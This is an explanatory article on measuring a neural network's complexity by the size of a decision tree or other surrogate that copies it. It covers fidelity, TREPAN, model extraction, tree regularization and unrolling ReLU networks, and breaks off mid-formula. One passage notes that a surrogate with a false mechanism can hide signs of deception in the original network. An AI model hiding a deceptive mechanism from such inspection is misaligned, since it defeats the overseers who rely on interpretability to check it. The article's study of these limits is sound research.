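# Measuring a neural network's complexity by the size of a simpler model that copies it

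## What does it mean to measure a network by the size of a simpler model that copies it?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input, such as a photograph or a row of medical measurements, passes it through layers of simple units, and returns an output, such as a label or a price. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the products, and applies a fixed rule to the total. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are mostly right. A network can have billions of weights, and a person reading a list of them would learn almost nothing about what the function does.

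One response is to build a simpler model that gives nearly the same outputs, and to study that instead. Such a copy is called a surrogate, a proxy or a shadow model (Hall, 2018, *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning*). The usual choice is a decision tree, which works like a flow chart. Each answer to a yes-or-no question about the input leads either to another question or to a leaf, which holds the output. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, gives rule lists and linear formulas with few terms as other examples. The surrogate class is the kind of model that a surrogate is allowed to be.

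The size of the smallest simple model that copies a network well, such as a decision tree, can serve as a measure of the network's complexity. A network seems to have learned something simple if a tree with six leaves can reproduce it, and something complicated if every good copy needs thousands. Some people also use this size to judge how well anyone could explain the network. *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (2019) applies this reasoning to text classifiers that shared a single architecture. Trees copying the classifier for an Amazon dataset needed more than 5,500 nodes to match it with a score of 85%, while a few hundred nodes gave a score of 89% for an ArXiv dataset. The paper interprets the gap as a sign that the Amazon task is far more complex, though both networks handled their tasks well.

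### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity is how often, or how closely, a surrogate agrees with the network, while accuracy is how often a model agrees with the truth. Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, reported both for trees they extracted by querying networks. On a heart-disease dataset, the tree agreed with the network on 94.1% of test cases and was correct on 81.8%, while the network was correct on 84.5%. On a DNA dataset, the tree was correct more often (87.6%) than it agreed with the network (85.7%). For a two-way question, those figures imply that the tree was right on roughly 6% of cases where the network was wrong. Those cases make the tree a better predictor, but they count as errors when it is used to describe the network.

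A practical advantage of fidelity is that we can measure it without knowing the correct answers, by running both models on the same inputs and counting how often they disagree.

A copy with high fidelity to a network can still lose what made the network good. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear surrogate, a weighted sum of the inputs, to the network's predictions. Each model was scored by R², the share of variation it accounts for, where 1 is perfect. The surrogate scored 0.92 against the network's predictions but only 0.67 against the true costs, on which the network scored 0.87 and an ordinary linear model fitted directly to the data scored 0.78. The two linear models have the same form, so with ample data they would coincide unless the network's errors followed a linear pattern. The surrogate therefore probably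 scored lower than the ordinary linear model because it copied the network's mistakes.

### The definition, and what it leaves open

Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, supplies the piece that a formal definition needs. Let f be the network, g a surrogate from class G, and D the distribution from which inputs x come. The surrogate's error is the probability P(g(x) ≠ f(x)), and its fidelity is one minus that. Surrogate size is then the smallest size that keeps the error within a tolerance e:

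size(f; G, D, e) = min { |g| : g ∈ G and P(g(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ e }

For outputs that are numbers rather than labels, a measure such as R² replaces the probability of disagreement.

Of the terms on the left-hand side, only f is the network. The analyst picks G, D and e, and also decides what |g| counts. For trees, it might count leaves or measure the depth of the longest path. *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) uses depth, while *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (2019) uses average path length, the mean number of tests per input. Sizes are even harder to compare across model classes, because a leaf and a linear coefficient have no common unit. *Explaining Any ML Model?* (2022) points out that there is no universal definition of model complexity, which makes it hard to choose between types of surrogate.

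Some choices of surrogate and tolerance give no such number. Eshbaugh also trained a network on the wavy function x·sin(x), which it learned almost perfectly. The best straight line accounted for none of the variation in the network's output, so no linear surrogate can meet a strict tolerance in this case.

Published experiments give only an upper bound on surrogate size. Boix-Adserà notes that finding the smallest decision tree that fits a set of examples is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case. In practice, researchers build a tree greedily and report its size. For the Amazon classifier, a tree with 5,500 nodes is enough, but a much smaller one might also work.

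### A network with four inputs

For example, a network might take four inputs, x₁ to x₄, each 0 or 1, with all sixteen combinations equally likely. Its single unit computes 3x₁ − x₂ − x₃ − x₄ and outputs 1 if the total is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. The output is 1 exactly when x₁ = 1 and at least one other input is 0, so seven combinations give 1 and nine give 0.

Now copy it with decision trees that test one input at a time, and count leaves.

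A tree with one leaf gives the same output for every input. The better constant is 0, which agrees with the network on 9/16 of inputs. A tree with two leaves can test x₁ and output its value. It is wrong only on the all-ones input, so its fidelity is 15/16. The exact tree has five leaves. It tests x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄ in order and stops at the first 0. It outputs 0 if that 0 is at x₁ and 1 if it is at x₂, x₃ or x₄. If all four are 1, it outputs 0.

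No smaller tree is exact. Starting from the all-ones input, changing x₂, x₃ or x₄ alone changes the network's output, so the path that this input follows must test all three. If the path also tests x₁, it has four tests, so the tree has at least five leaves. If it doesn't, each of the three branches leading off the path must test x₁, so the tree has at least seven leaves. Any inexact tree has an error of at least 1/16, so trees with three or four leaves can be no more accurate than the tree with two.

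The size-fidelity frontier is the best reachable fidelity plotted against the number of leaves. For this network, it starts at 9/16 with one leaf, rises to 15/16 at two, stays there through three and four, and reaches 1 at five. The last three leaves are needed only to match the network on a single input. The network's surrogate size is therefore five leaves for a tolerance e below 1/16, two for e from 1/16 to just below 7/16, and one for e of 7/16 or more.

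*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) writes the choice between fidelity and simplicity as one formula to minimise, the misfit plus λ times the size, where λ is the penalty per unit of size. In the example, with error as the misfit, a λ above 3/8 per leaf selects the constant, a λ between 1/48 and 3/8 selects the two-leaf tree, and a λ below 1/48 selects the exact tree. No λ selects three or four leaves. *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (2025) examines the trade-off itself rather than settling on one weighting in advance. This seems better, since a single point doesn't show whether the next leaf would have reduced the misfit a lot or not at all.

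The measured complexity depends on the input distribution, the class of simpler models, and how size is counted. If the all-ones input never occurs, a tree with two leaves copies the network exactly. If that input makes up half of all cases and the other fifteen share the rest equally, the tree that repeats x₁ drops to a fidelity of 1/2, while always outputting 0 achieves 23/30. With single units of the kind the network uses as the class, one unit is an exact copy. The exact tree has five leaves and a depth of four, but its average path length is only 1.875 because half of all inputs reach a leaf after the first question.

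The example also shows how fidelity differs from accuracy. Suppose the right answer is x₁, and the network's treatment of the all-ones input is a flaw it learned in training. Then the two-leaf tree is always right, unlike the network, and the three extra leaves of the exact copy describe only the flaw.

### Compression and distillation

Compression and distillation are two ways to get a smaller model from a network. Compression edits the existing network by removing weights (pruning), rounding them to fewer digits (quantization) or storing them in a shorter code. Distillation fits a new model, the student, to the outputs of the original network, the teacher. The student can be a different kind of model, and it need not be smaller. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) describes a variant in which the two share an architecture and the student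 can outperform the teacher.

Researchers do not consistently distinguish "compression" from "distillation", partly for historical reasons. *Model compression* (Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil, 2006) introduced what most people now call distillation. The paper compressed ensembles, in which hundreds or thousands of models make a prediction together. Ensembles were often the most accurate systems available, but they took too much storage and time for a search engine or a hand-held device. The method ran unlabelled inputs through the ensemble, collected its scores, and trained one small network to reproduce them. *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (Ba and Caruana, 2014) reports that the small networks had a thousandth as many parameters as the ensembles and were often just as accurate.

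Ba and Caruana then used the method to test whether deep networks, which have many layers, learn functions that shallow ones cannot represent. They trained networks with a single hidden layer to imitate an ensemble of deep networks on speech recordings. These shallow copies did about as well as individual deep networks, while shallow networks trained on the original labels did worse.

The name "distillation" comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They argued that people had wrongly identified a network's knowledge with its weights, when the better view is that the knowledge is the mapping from inputs to outputs, which another model can carry. Much of that mapping sits in the probabilities of wrong answers. A network that reads a handwritten 2 correctly may still give a tiny probability to 3 and a far tinier one to 7, and those ratios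 record what this particular 2 looks like. To bring them out, the method divides the network's raw scores zᵢ by a "temperature" T before converting them to probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A higher T flattens the probabilities, so the student learns from the small ones too. On handwritten digits, the large network made 67 test errors. A smaller network made 146 when trained in the ordinary way, and 74 when it also had to match the large network's softened outputs at T = 20. In another test, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training examples. After they corrected a single offset, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, because it had learned about 3s from the small probabilities of "3" that the large network gave to images of other digits.

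### Why not count the weights?

The number of parameters, meaning the weights and other settings that training adjusts, is an obvious but flawed measure of a network's complexity, because networks with the same number can compute functions of different complexity. In the four-input example, a unit with four weights and a threshold has five parameters whatever their values. With weights 1, 0, 0, 0 and threshold 1, the unit outputs x₁, and the exact tree has two leaves. With weights 3, −1, −1, −1 and threshold 1, it is the network above, and the exact tree has five leaves. With weights 1, 1, 1, 1 and threshold 2, it checks whether at least two inputs are 1, and the exact tree needs ten leaves. The number of parameters can also grow without changing the function, as when a network averages the outputs of a thousand copies of one unit.

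In real networks, too, the parameter count limits what a network can compute but doesn't determine what it does compute. In Ba and Caruana's speech experiments, a shallow network with about 180 million parameters had an error rate of 23.6% when trained on the original labels. A network of the same shape and size had an error rate of 20.0% when trained to imitate the deep ensemble. A deep network with 12 million parameters had an error rate of 21.9%, lower than that of the shallow network trained on the labels. Ba and Caruana concluded that the complexity of a learned model and the size of the representation best suited to learning it "are different things".

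Surrogate size at least depends on the function, but it is also biased by the kind of surrogate used. The rule "at least two of the four" is simple, and a decision tree needs ten leaves for it only because trees that test one input at a time represent counting rules inefficiently.

### Same outputs, different steps

Fidelity concerns only outputs. An explanation is mechanistically faithful if its internal steps also match the network's. The five-leaf tree has perfect fidelity but is not mechanistically faithful, because it runs its tests in order and usually stops early, while the network adds up all four inputs every time. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define this property more precisely and call it explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is faithful in this sense to the extent that the intermediate values it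 predicts at each layer closely match the network's, over a given distribution of inputs.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares the problem to sorting, where many different procedures produce the same sorted list. The note, which Olah labels very preliminary, then gives an example of a copy going wrong. The original model computes the absolute value of each input with two units, one for positive numbers and one for negative. The copy is a transcoder, a replacement layer that learns to predict the original's output while keeping few of its units active. When trained on varied inputs, the transcoder learned the same two-unit solution. But when Olah made one input, with 1 in its first three positions and 0 elsewhere, account for 5% of the training data, the transcoder developed a unit, absent from the original, that detected that input and produced its answer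 directly.

The false mechanism matters for using size as a measure because the pressure towards a more economical copy produced it. Training penalised the transcoder for every active unit, and memorising the repeated input let it use one unit instead of three. Olah found that the false mechanism appeared only when both the penalty and the repetition were present.

A copy with the wrong mechanism may do no harm on familiar inputs, but it can behave differently from the network on unfamiliar ones. It can also mislead anyone who searches it for a particular mechanism. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls this the proxy fidelity problem and gives the example of looking for signs of deception. Failing to find a deceptive mechanism in the copy does not show that the network lacks one.

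## How is a decision tree extracted from a network, and how is its size counted?

Programs that learn decision trees usually work from a fixed table of labelled examples. They try every yes-or-no test, keep the one that best separates the labels, split the examples into two branches by their answers, and repeat on each branch. After five levels of tests, a thousand examples leave only about thirty per branch, so the program has little data for choosing the lowest tests. Someone copying a network doesn't have this problem, because the network can label any input, including inputs nobody has recorded.

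### TREPAN

Craven and Shavlik built their extraction algorithm, TREPAN, around this advantage. TREPAN first replaces the labels in the training data with the network's outputs. It estimates how often each feature takes each value, so it can generate new inputs later. Then it grows the tree one node at a time.

To decide which node to expand, TREPAN gives every unfinished node n a score:

reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

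Here reach(n) is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity(n) is the tree's fidelity on those inputs. The product is the share of all inputs on which the tree and the network disagree at that node. A node that receives 40% of inputs and matches the network on 90% of them scores 0.04. A node that receives 10% of inputs and matches the network on half of them scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands it first.

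TREPAN uses at least 1,000 inputs to choose the test for a node. If too few training examples reach the node, it generates more by drawing a random value for each feature, within the limits set by the earlier tests on the path, and uses the network to label them. It finds the best test on a single feature, then tries to improve it by building an "m-of-n" test, which an input passes if it meets at least m of n listed conditions. Each step of this search adds one condition and either keeps m the same or raises it by one.

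A branch ends in a leaf once the samples show, with 95% confidence, that the network gives the same output for at least 95% of the inputs that reach it. In the experiments, the tree stopped growing at 15 internal nodes (nodes that hold a test), as many as in a full tree with four levels of tests.

Within that limit, the trees matched their networks' predictions on 95.9% of test cases for US Congress voting records, and on 92.4% for recognising stretches of DNA that code for proteins. TREPAN doesn't use the network's internal structure, so it doesn't matter how the network is built. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, also applied it to ensembles of networks, and to tasks involving exchange rates and elevator control.

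TREPAN grows the most useful node first, so the trees it builds before reaching its limit roughly show the best fidelity achievable at each size. A single run therefore gives a curve of fidelity against size as well as a final size.

### Model extraction

TREPAN, as Craven and Shavlik first described it, samples each feature's value separately. It can therefore combine values that never occur together and use nodes to describe how the network treats those cases. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, instead modelled the inputs with a mixture of Gaussian distributions (bell curves) fitted to the training data. This keeps some of the relations between features because each Gaussian can cover a different cluster of cases.

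Their algorithm then grows a tree greedily, taking at each step the test that most reduces Gini impurity, the chance that two random inputs at the same node have different labels. For every node, it draws n fresh inputs directly from the part of the mixture that satisfies the conditions on the path, and labels them with the model it is copying. An older method, born-again trees, draws from the whole distribution and discards inputs that don't reach the node, which leaves few new samples deep in the tree.

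Bastani and colleagues compared their trees with those of CART, a standard tree learner that draws no fresh samples. They measured fidelity with F1, which combines false alarms and misses into one score, where 1 is perfect. For neural networks trained on three medical datasets, their trees scored modestly higher than CART's, with 0.997 against 0.964 on dermatology, 0.956 against 0.949 on breast cancer, and 0.842 against 0.820 on prostate cancer.

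The paper also proves that, as n grows, the extracted tree converges to the "exact greedy tree", which the same procedure would build from unlimited data. This guarantee is about sampling and does not show that the exact greedy tree is the smallest tree that copies the model.

### Why an extracted tree gives only an upper bound

A greedy search can miss the smallest tree. Suppose, for example, that a network takes three inputs, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and outputs x₂ when x₁ is 1 and x₃ when x₁ is 0. The smallest exact tree tests x₁ first, then whichever of x₂ and x₃ determines the output, and has four leaves.

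A greedy method doesn't find this tree. The output is 1 half the time whatever x₁ is, so testing x₁ first appears useless. Testing x₂ looks better, because the output is 1 three times out of four when x₂ is 1, and one time out of four when it is 0. The greedy method therefore starts with x₂ or the equally good x₃. It then has to test both remaining inputs on each branch, which produces a tree with six leaves. More samples would not help, since these are already the exact probabilities.

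A search that looks further ahead would solve this case, but finding the smallest tree is NP-hard in general. *Properly Learning Decision Trees with Queries Is NP-Hard* (2023) proves that this holds even for a learner that can query the function freely, as someone copying a network can. *Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning* (2024) extends the result to the easier goal of getting within a constant factor of the smallest size. Boix-Adserà avoids this difficulty by using the network's weights as well as its outputs, under assumptions about how the network represents information.

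Extracting a small tree with high fidelity proves that the surrogate size is small, provided the test sample measures fidelity accurately. If the extracted tree is large, the search may just have missed a smaller one that copies the network equally well.

### Leaves, nodes, depth and path length

Papers count the size of a tree in several ways, some of which can be converted into each other. A tree of yes-or-no tests with L leaves has L − 1 internal nodes and 2L − 1 nodes in total. The 31-node tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted from a model of diabetes risk therefore has 15 internal nodes, the same number as TREPAN's limit.

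Depth and average path length measure different things. A tree of depth d can have anywhere from d + 1 to 2^d leaves. The table gives the counts for exact trees of three four-input functions from the previous section, assuming all sixteen input combinations are equally likely.

| Function | Leaves | All nodes | Depth | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ is 1 and at least one other input is 0 | 5 | 9 | 4 | 1.875 |
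| At least two of the four inputs are 1 | 10 | 19 | 4 | 3.125 |

The trees for the last two functions have the same depth, though one has twice as many leaves as the other. Depth measures the effort of following the tree in the worst case, and average path length measures it in a typical case. The number of leaves or nodes is closer to a measure of the effort of reading the whole tree.

Average path length also depends on which inputs are common. If x₁ were 0 in 90% of cases, the average for the five-leaf tree would fall from 1.875 to 1.175, with no change to the tree. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* prefers this measure because it counts the steps a person would take, on average, to work out a prediction by hand. A count of all nodes might penalise a tree that has short paths for most inputs and long paths only for a few outliers.

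All of these counts assume that each test uses one feature. With m-of-n tests, the ten-leaf tree in the table shrinks to two leaves, because "at least two of the four" is now a single test. Craven and Shavlik therefore also counted symbols, counting an ordinary test as one symbol and an m-of-n test as n. On the voting data, TREPAN's trees averaged 11.2 internal nodes, against 20.1 for trees that C4.5, a conventional learner, built directly from the data. By symbols, TREPAN's trees were slightly larger, at 20.8 against 20.1. On the protein task, TREPAN's trees were much smaller by either count, with 10 nodes and 36 symbols against C4.5's 155 of each. Only experiments on human readers could settle whether one test with four conditions is easier to follow than four separate tests.

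### The effective number of leaves

A tree can have many leaves that hardly any input reaches. *Generalization in decision trees and DNF* (Golea, Bartlett and colleagues, 1997) proposed a measure that discounts such leaves, to explain why large trees often predict new cases better than the theory of the time implied. It starts by comparing two trees. Tree A has far more leaves than tree B, but a few of A's leaves handle most cases, while B spreads its cases evenly across its leaves. A is arguably simpler, because a small tree could approximate it well.

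If a tree has N leaves and a share Pᵢ of the training examples reaches leaf i, the effective number of leaves is:

N_eff = N × (1 − Σᵢ (Pᵢ − 1/N)²)

This equals N when every leaf receives the same share and falls to 1 when a single leaf receives everything. Golea and colleagues proved that if a tree fits all m of its training examples, its error rate on new cases is, with high probability, at most a constant times

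√(N_eff × V × log²m × log d / m)

where d is the maximum depth and V measures how rich the set of allowed tests is. The labels in this theorem can come from anywhere, including a network, in which case it limits how often a surrogate will disagree with the network on new inputs. That use requires a plain random sample of inputs, however, and TREPAN and model extraction both choose their samples node by node.

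The formula discounts rare leaves less than the example of the two trees suggests. If one leaf of a 1,000-leaf tree receives 90% of cases and the others share the rest equally, the effective number of leaves is about 191. If ten leaves share that 90% equally, the number rises to about 920, close to the 1,000 of a perfectly even tree. Yet a tree pruned to just the paths leading to those ten leaves would still agree with the full tree on at least 90% of cases. Golea and colleagues acknowledge that a single number is unlikely to give the best bound for every distribution. Surrogate size with a tolerance seems closer to their original idea, since it drops the rare leaves and counts the rest.

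### Training a network that a small tree can copy

Extraction takes the network as given, and the result may be too large to be useful. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, observes that a tree must sometimes be quite deep to match a network, which defeats the purpose of extracting it. Tree regularization, which Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues describe in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, changes the network instead. It trains the network to make good predictions and to be easy for a small tree to copy, by minimising:

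prediction error + λ × average path length

A larger λ puts more weight on simplicity. To get the path length, the method runs the network on the training inputs, turns its outputs into yes-or-no predictions, fits a tree to those predictions with standard software, and averages the number of tests the tree applies to each input. A separate setting fixes the minimum number of examples in each leaf.

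Networks learn by gradients, which measure how the quantity being minimised would respond to a tiny change in each weight. Path length has no useful gradient, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the fitted tree unchanged and occasionally makes it jump to a different shape. Wu and colleagues solved this by training a second network to predict the resulting tree's path length from all the weights of the first. The predictions vary smoothly with those weights, so they have a gradient that training can follow towards shorter trees.

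The second network is trained on examples of weights paired with their true path lengths. Training the first network produces these examples, but there are too few at the start, and older ones become misleading as the weights change. Wu and colleagues therefore added examples from randomly chosen weights and from other training runs, and kept only recent examples from the main run. With these changes, the method handled networks with hundreds of units. It would be hard to apply to a network with billions of weights, because every weight is an input to the second network.

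Wu and colleagues first compared the tree penalty with L1 and L2 penalties, two common methods that push weights towards zero. The correct boundary between the two classes of points was a parabola, and some labels near it were wrong. Strong L1 and L2 penalties gave straight boundaries that predicted poorly. The tree penalty gave boundaries made of horizontal and vertical steps, which were more accurate at the same short path length. In a second artificial task, which used sequences, networks with the tree penalty reached an AUC of about 0.9 at a path length of 10, while those with L1 and L2 penalties reached it only at path lengths above 25. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

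They then trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, on three real datasets. The table shows the gains over networks with L1 or L2 penalties at similar path lengths.

| Task | Data | Path length | Gain in AUC | Fidelity of the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes and treatment in sepsis | 11,786 patients, 35 hourly measurements | 20–30 | 0.05–0.15 | 0.81–0.93 |
| Outcomes of HIV therapy | 53,236 patients, 40 features per visit | 10–15 | 0.03–0.15 | 0.84–0.93 |
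| Detecting consonants such as "b" and "d" in speech | 6,303 spoken sentences, 26 features | 20–30 | 0.05–0.15 | 0.85 |

Trees trained directly on the data did not reach the same accuracy at these path lengths.

A single average can hide large differences between groups of cases, so Wu and colleagues also developed a regional version of the penalty. It divides the inputs into expert-chosen groups, such as patients in different intensive care units, fits a tree in each group, and penalises only the group with the longest average path. On an artificial problem with five regions, a network with no penalty was 83.0% accurate with an average path length of 17.9. The ordinary tree penalty flattened the boundary and lost the differences between regions, cutting the length to 6.3 but raising accuracy only to 84.5%. The regional version reached 93.1% with a length of 8.2.

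### Does the penalty simplify the network?

The penalty changes the function that the network computes, as the stepped boundaries in the parabola test show. It favors functions that are simple for a tree that tests one feature at a time. A single unit of a network can easily produce a sloping straight boundary, but such a tree can only approximate it with steps. The penalty therefore discourages sloping lines, even though most other measures would count them as simple.

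The penalty also does not encourage simpler steps inside the network. The tree copies only the network's outputs, so two networks with identical outputs have the same true path length even if their internal workings differ.

The tree's size can also miss some of the complexity in the network's outputs. In the medical and speech experiments, each leaf had to hold at least 1,000 training examples, so the tree could not give a smaller group its own leaf even if the network treated that group unusually. When predicting in-hospital deaths among the sepsis patients, the tree and the network disagreed on almost 19% of test cases. Wu and colleagues consider some disagreement desirable because they want the network to do better than a small tree on difficult cases. That is reasonable if the aim is accurate prediction, but it complicates the claim to have found models that are both accurate and simple,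 because the AUC was measured on the network and the path length on the tree.

The fidelity scores are also hard to judge without a baseline. If a network rarely predicts death, a tree with one leaf that always predicts survival would agree with it most of the time. The paper doesn't report the fidelity of such a tree.

The results support only the conclusion that the penalty produces networks whose outputs a short tree can copy fairly well. A better test of whether the networks became simpler in a broader sense would be to copy them with a different kind of surrogate, such as rule lists or short linear formulas, and see whether those shrank too.

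### How much the method matters

The best recent evidence on how much size depends on the extraction method comes from random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, rather than from neural networks. In *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) used 12 methods to copy forests of 500 trees. They tried to apply the same limit to every method: each leaf had to hold at least 10% of the training cases, which restricts a single tree to at most ten leaves and nine tests. They measured size by counting "decisions", which could be tests in a tree, conditions in a rule or coefficients in a linear formula.

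The table shows the sizes on simulated tasks where the forest predicted a number.

| Method | Decisions | Did the common limit apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial representative tree, built to resemble the forest's trees | 3–4 | Yes |
| Several tree and rule methods, including CART fitted to the forest's predictions | Generally under 10 | Yes, or a close equivalent |
| SIRUS, a weighted set of rules | About 14–15 | No, it had its own limit of ten short rules |
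| Linear formula | Up to 77 | No |
| Node harvest, a weighted set of overlapping rules | Up to 103 | Only loosely |
| Most representative tree, picked unchanged from the forest | Up to 671 | No |

Most of the range in size, from 3 to 671, comes from methods that the limit barely constrained. Among the methods it did constrain, sizes still differed by a factor of two or three. The methods at both extremes rely on the forest's own trees, so neither could be applied to a neural network. Most of the others need only the forest's predictions and would work on a network in the same way.

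A larger copy did not necessarily match the forest better. In the simulation where the representative tree had 671 decisions, its predictions were further from the forest's than those of any other method. Small counts could also mislead. A method called SLIM, which puts a linear formula in each leaf of a small tree, came closest to the forest's predictions on 23 of 28 real datasets with numerical outcomes, but it looks small partly because the count ignores the formulas' coefficients. Another method, GUIDE, often had a size of zero because it fitted one linear formula to all the data and made no splits.

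### Different runs, different trees

Even a single method can give different trees for the same model. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from a random forest for diabetes risk and checked how often nodes in the same position held exactly the same test. The average agreement between two trees rose from 0.52 with 2,000 samples per node to 0.67 with 20,000. The convergence theorem predicts this improvement, but a third of the tests still differed between runs. For born-again trees, the agreement was only 0.22 and 0.25, respectively.

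In the tree regularization experiments, the randomness came from retraining the network from different starting weights. With a strong penalty, seven of ten runs on the artificial sequence task produced trees with the same structure, and the other three produced similar trees. With a weak penalty, the trees varied widely in size and shape. Some of this variation reflects real differences between the networks, since each run produced a different one.

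Some tree learners consider only a random selection of features at each step, so they can give different path lengths for the same unchanged network. Wu and colleagues found that this made path length harder for their second network to predict, so they fixed the random seed, the number that determines the learner's random choices. They also pruned branches that made no difference to performance on held-out data. Fixing the seed makes the measurement repeatable, but another seed might have given a different number. *Controlling Complexity and Accuracy of Classification Decision Tree* (Bondarenko, 2019) examines a method that prunes the network and sorts its units' outputs into a few levels before extracting a tree, and shows how the settings for those steps affect the tree's accuracy.

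For measuring complexity, unstable size is a bigger problem than unstable structure, because two trees can use different splits and still have the same number of leaves. When sizes vary, it makes more sense to use the smallest tree that meets the required fidelity than to average the sizes, since every such tree gives a valid upper bound and the smallest gives the tightest one. A sensible procedure is to extract many trees with different seeds and methods, keep the smallest that meets the requirement, and then check its fidelity on fresh inputs. The smallest of many trees may have passed the first test by luck, and the second test is easy to run because the network supplies the labels.

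## How large must a surrogate be to match a network exactly?

A tree extracted by sampling is usually inexact and may be larger than necessary. For the most common kind of network, a direct conversion gives an exact tree without any search. Such trees can be enormous, and their size depends heavily on which tests they are allowed to use.

### Unrolling a network into a tree

In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, each hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant. If the total is positive, the unit is "on" and outputs the total. Otherwise it is "off" and outputs 0. All inputs that turn on the same units share one linear formula for the network's output, because units that are on pass their totals along unchanged and the others contribute nothing. The network's function is therefore piecewise linear, meaning its graph consists of flat pieces that meet at their edges. The set of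 inputs covered by one piece is a linear region.

*Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) uses this fact to convert a network into a tree. The tree first tests whether each first-layer unit is on, one at a time. Along any path, the states of these units are fixed, so the total in each second-layer unit is a linear formula in the original inputs. The tree tests whether each of these totals is positive, then does the same for the remaining layers. Each leaf holds the linear formula for the network's output.

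For example, a network can compute the absolute value of x with two units, one that outputs x when x is positive and one that outputs −x when x is negative. The tree tests x > 0 and then −x > 0, which gives four leaves. No input reaches the leaf where both units are on, and only x = 0 reaches the leaf where both are off. Removing the first of these leaves and merging the second with a neighbour reduces the tree to two leaves, with the formulas x and −x.

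A network with N hidden units gives a tree of depth N with up to 2^N leaves. A first layer of 64 units produces up to 2^64 branches, or about 18 billion billion, but many of these may be impossible for any input to reach. Aytekin trained a network with four hidden units to compute x² for x between −2.5 and 2.5. Its units multiplied negative totals by 0.3 instead of replacing them with 0, which still gives each unit two linear pieces. The full tree had 16 leaves, but only five could be reached.

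That tree is small enough to show what the network learned. The formula changes at −1.16, 0.11, 0.32 and 1, so the network did not learn that x² is symmetric around 0. Above x = 1, the network follows the line 3.47x − 2.83, which gives about 32 at x = 10, but the right answer is 100.

Even here, the tree stores 14 numbers, one more than the network's 13 parameters. For a second small network, which separates two crescent-shaped groups of points, the tree stores 39 numbers, compared with the network's 15. The network reuses the same weights for every input, while the tree stores the resulting formulas separately for each path.

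Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, keep the tree manageable by building only the branches that at least one training example follows. They compared their method, RENTT, with an earlier exact method on three small datasets. RENTT's running time grew roughly as the number of hidden units to the power of 1.3 to 1.5, while the earlier method's grew as about the 19th power. By extrapolation, RENTT would take 3 to 30 minutes to convert a network with 10,000 hidden units, but would need 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory. The earlier method would take more than 10^49 years.

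RENTT achieves this by leaving out most of the tree. Its tree can have at most one leaf per training example, so for a large network its size may reflect the amount of data more than the network's complexity. The tree matches the network exactly on any input whose on-off pattern occurred in training, but a new pattern requires a new branch. Aytekin's tree for the crescents included several leaves that no training example reached. RENTT would omit those leaves, which describe how the network behaves on unfamiliar inputs.

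The tests are also hard to read because each one can combine every input feature in a weighted sum. Monke and colleagues acknowledge that their trees may be too complex to understand directly and use them to calculate how much each feature contributes to the output.

### Counting linear regions

After we remove the impossible paths, the unrolled tree has one leaf for each on-off pattern that can occur. For a network with one hidden layer, geometry limits the number of patterns. With two inputs, each unit switches between on and off along a straight line in the plane, and the lines cut the plane into pieces, one for each pattern. The plane starts as one piece. Each new line crosses each earlier line at most once, so the k-th line adds at most k pieces. Ten lines therefore make at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 56 pieces.

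In general, n units and d inputs give at most

C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d)

regions, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of n. For n = 10 and d = 2, this is 1 + 10 + 45 = 56, compared with 2^10 = 1,024 conceivable patterns. The saving disappears when there are at least as many inputs as units, because the sum is then 2^n.

Additional layers can raise the maximum enormously. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, explain this by comparing a layer to a fold. If you fold a sheet of paper several times and cut through it once, the cut appears in many places when you unfold it. A layer can similarly map several separate parts of the input space to the same values, so that any boundary drawn by a later layer appears in all of them. For L layers of n units each, with n a multiple of d, they prove that some choice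 of weights gives at least

(n/d)^(d(L−1)) × [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d)]

regions. With two inputs and five layers of ten units, that is 25⁴ × 56, or about 21.9 million. A single layer with the same 50 units can have at most 1,276.

### How many regions do trained networks have?

Networks in practice come nowhere near these maximums, at least when they have few inputs. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, studied the average number of regions in networks with random weights. They proved an upper bound that does not depend on depth, given certain limits on the weights and constants. Their estimate for N units and d inputs, when N is much larger than d, is

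N^d / d!

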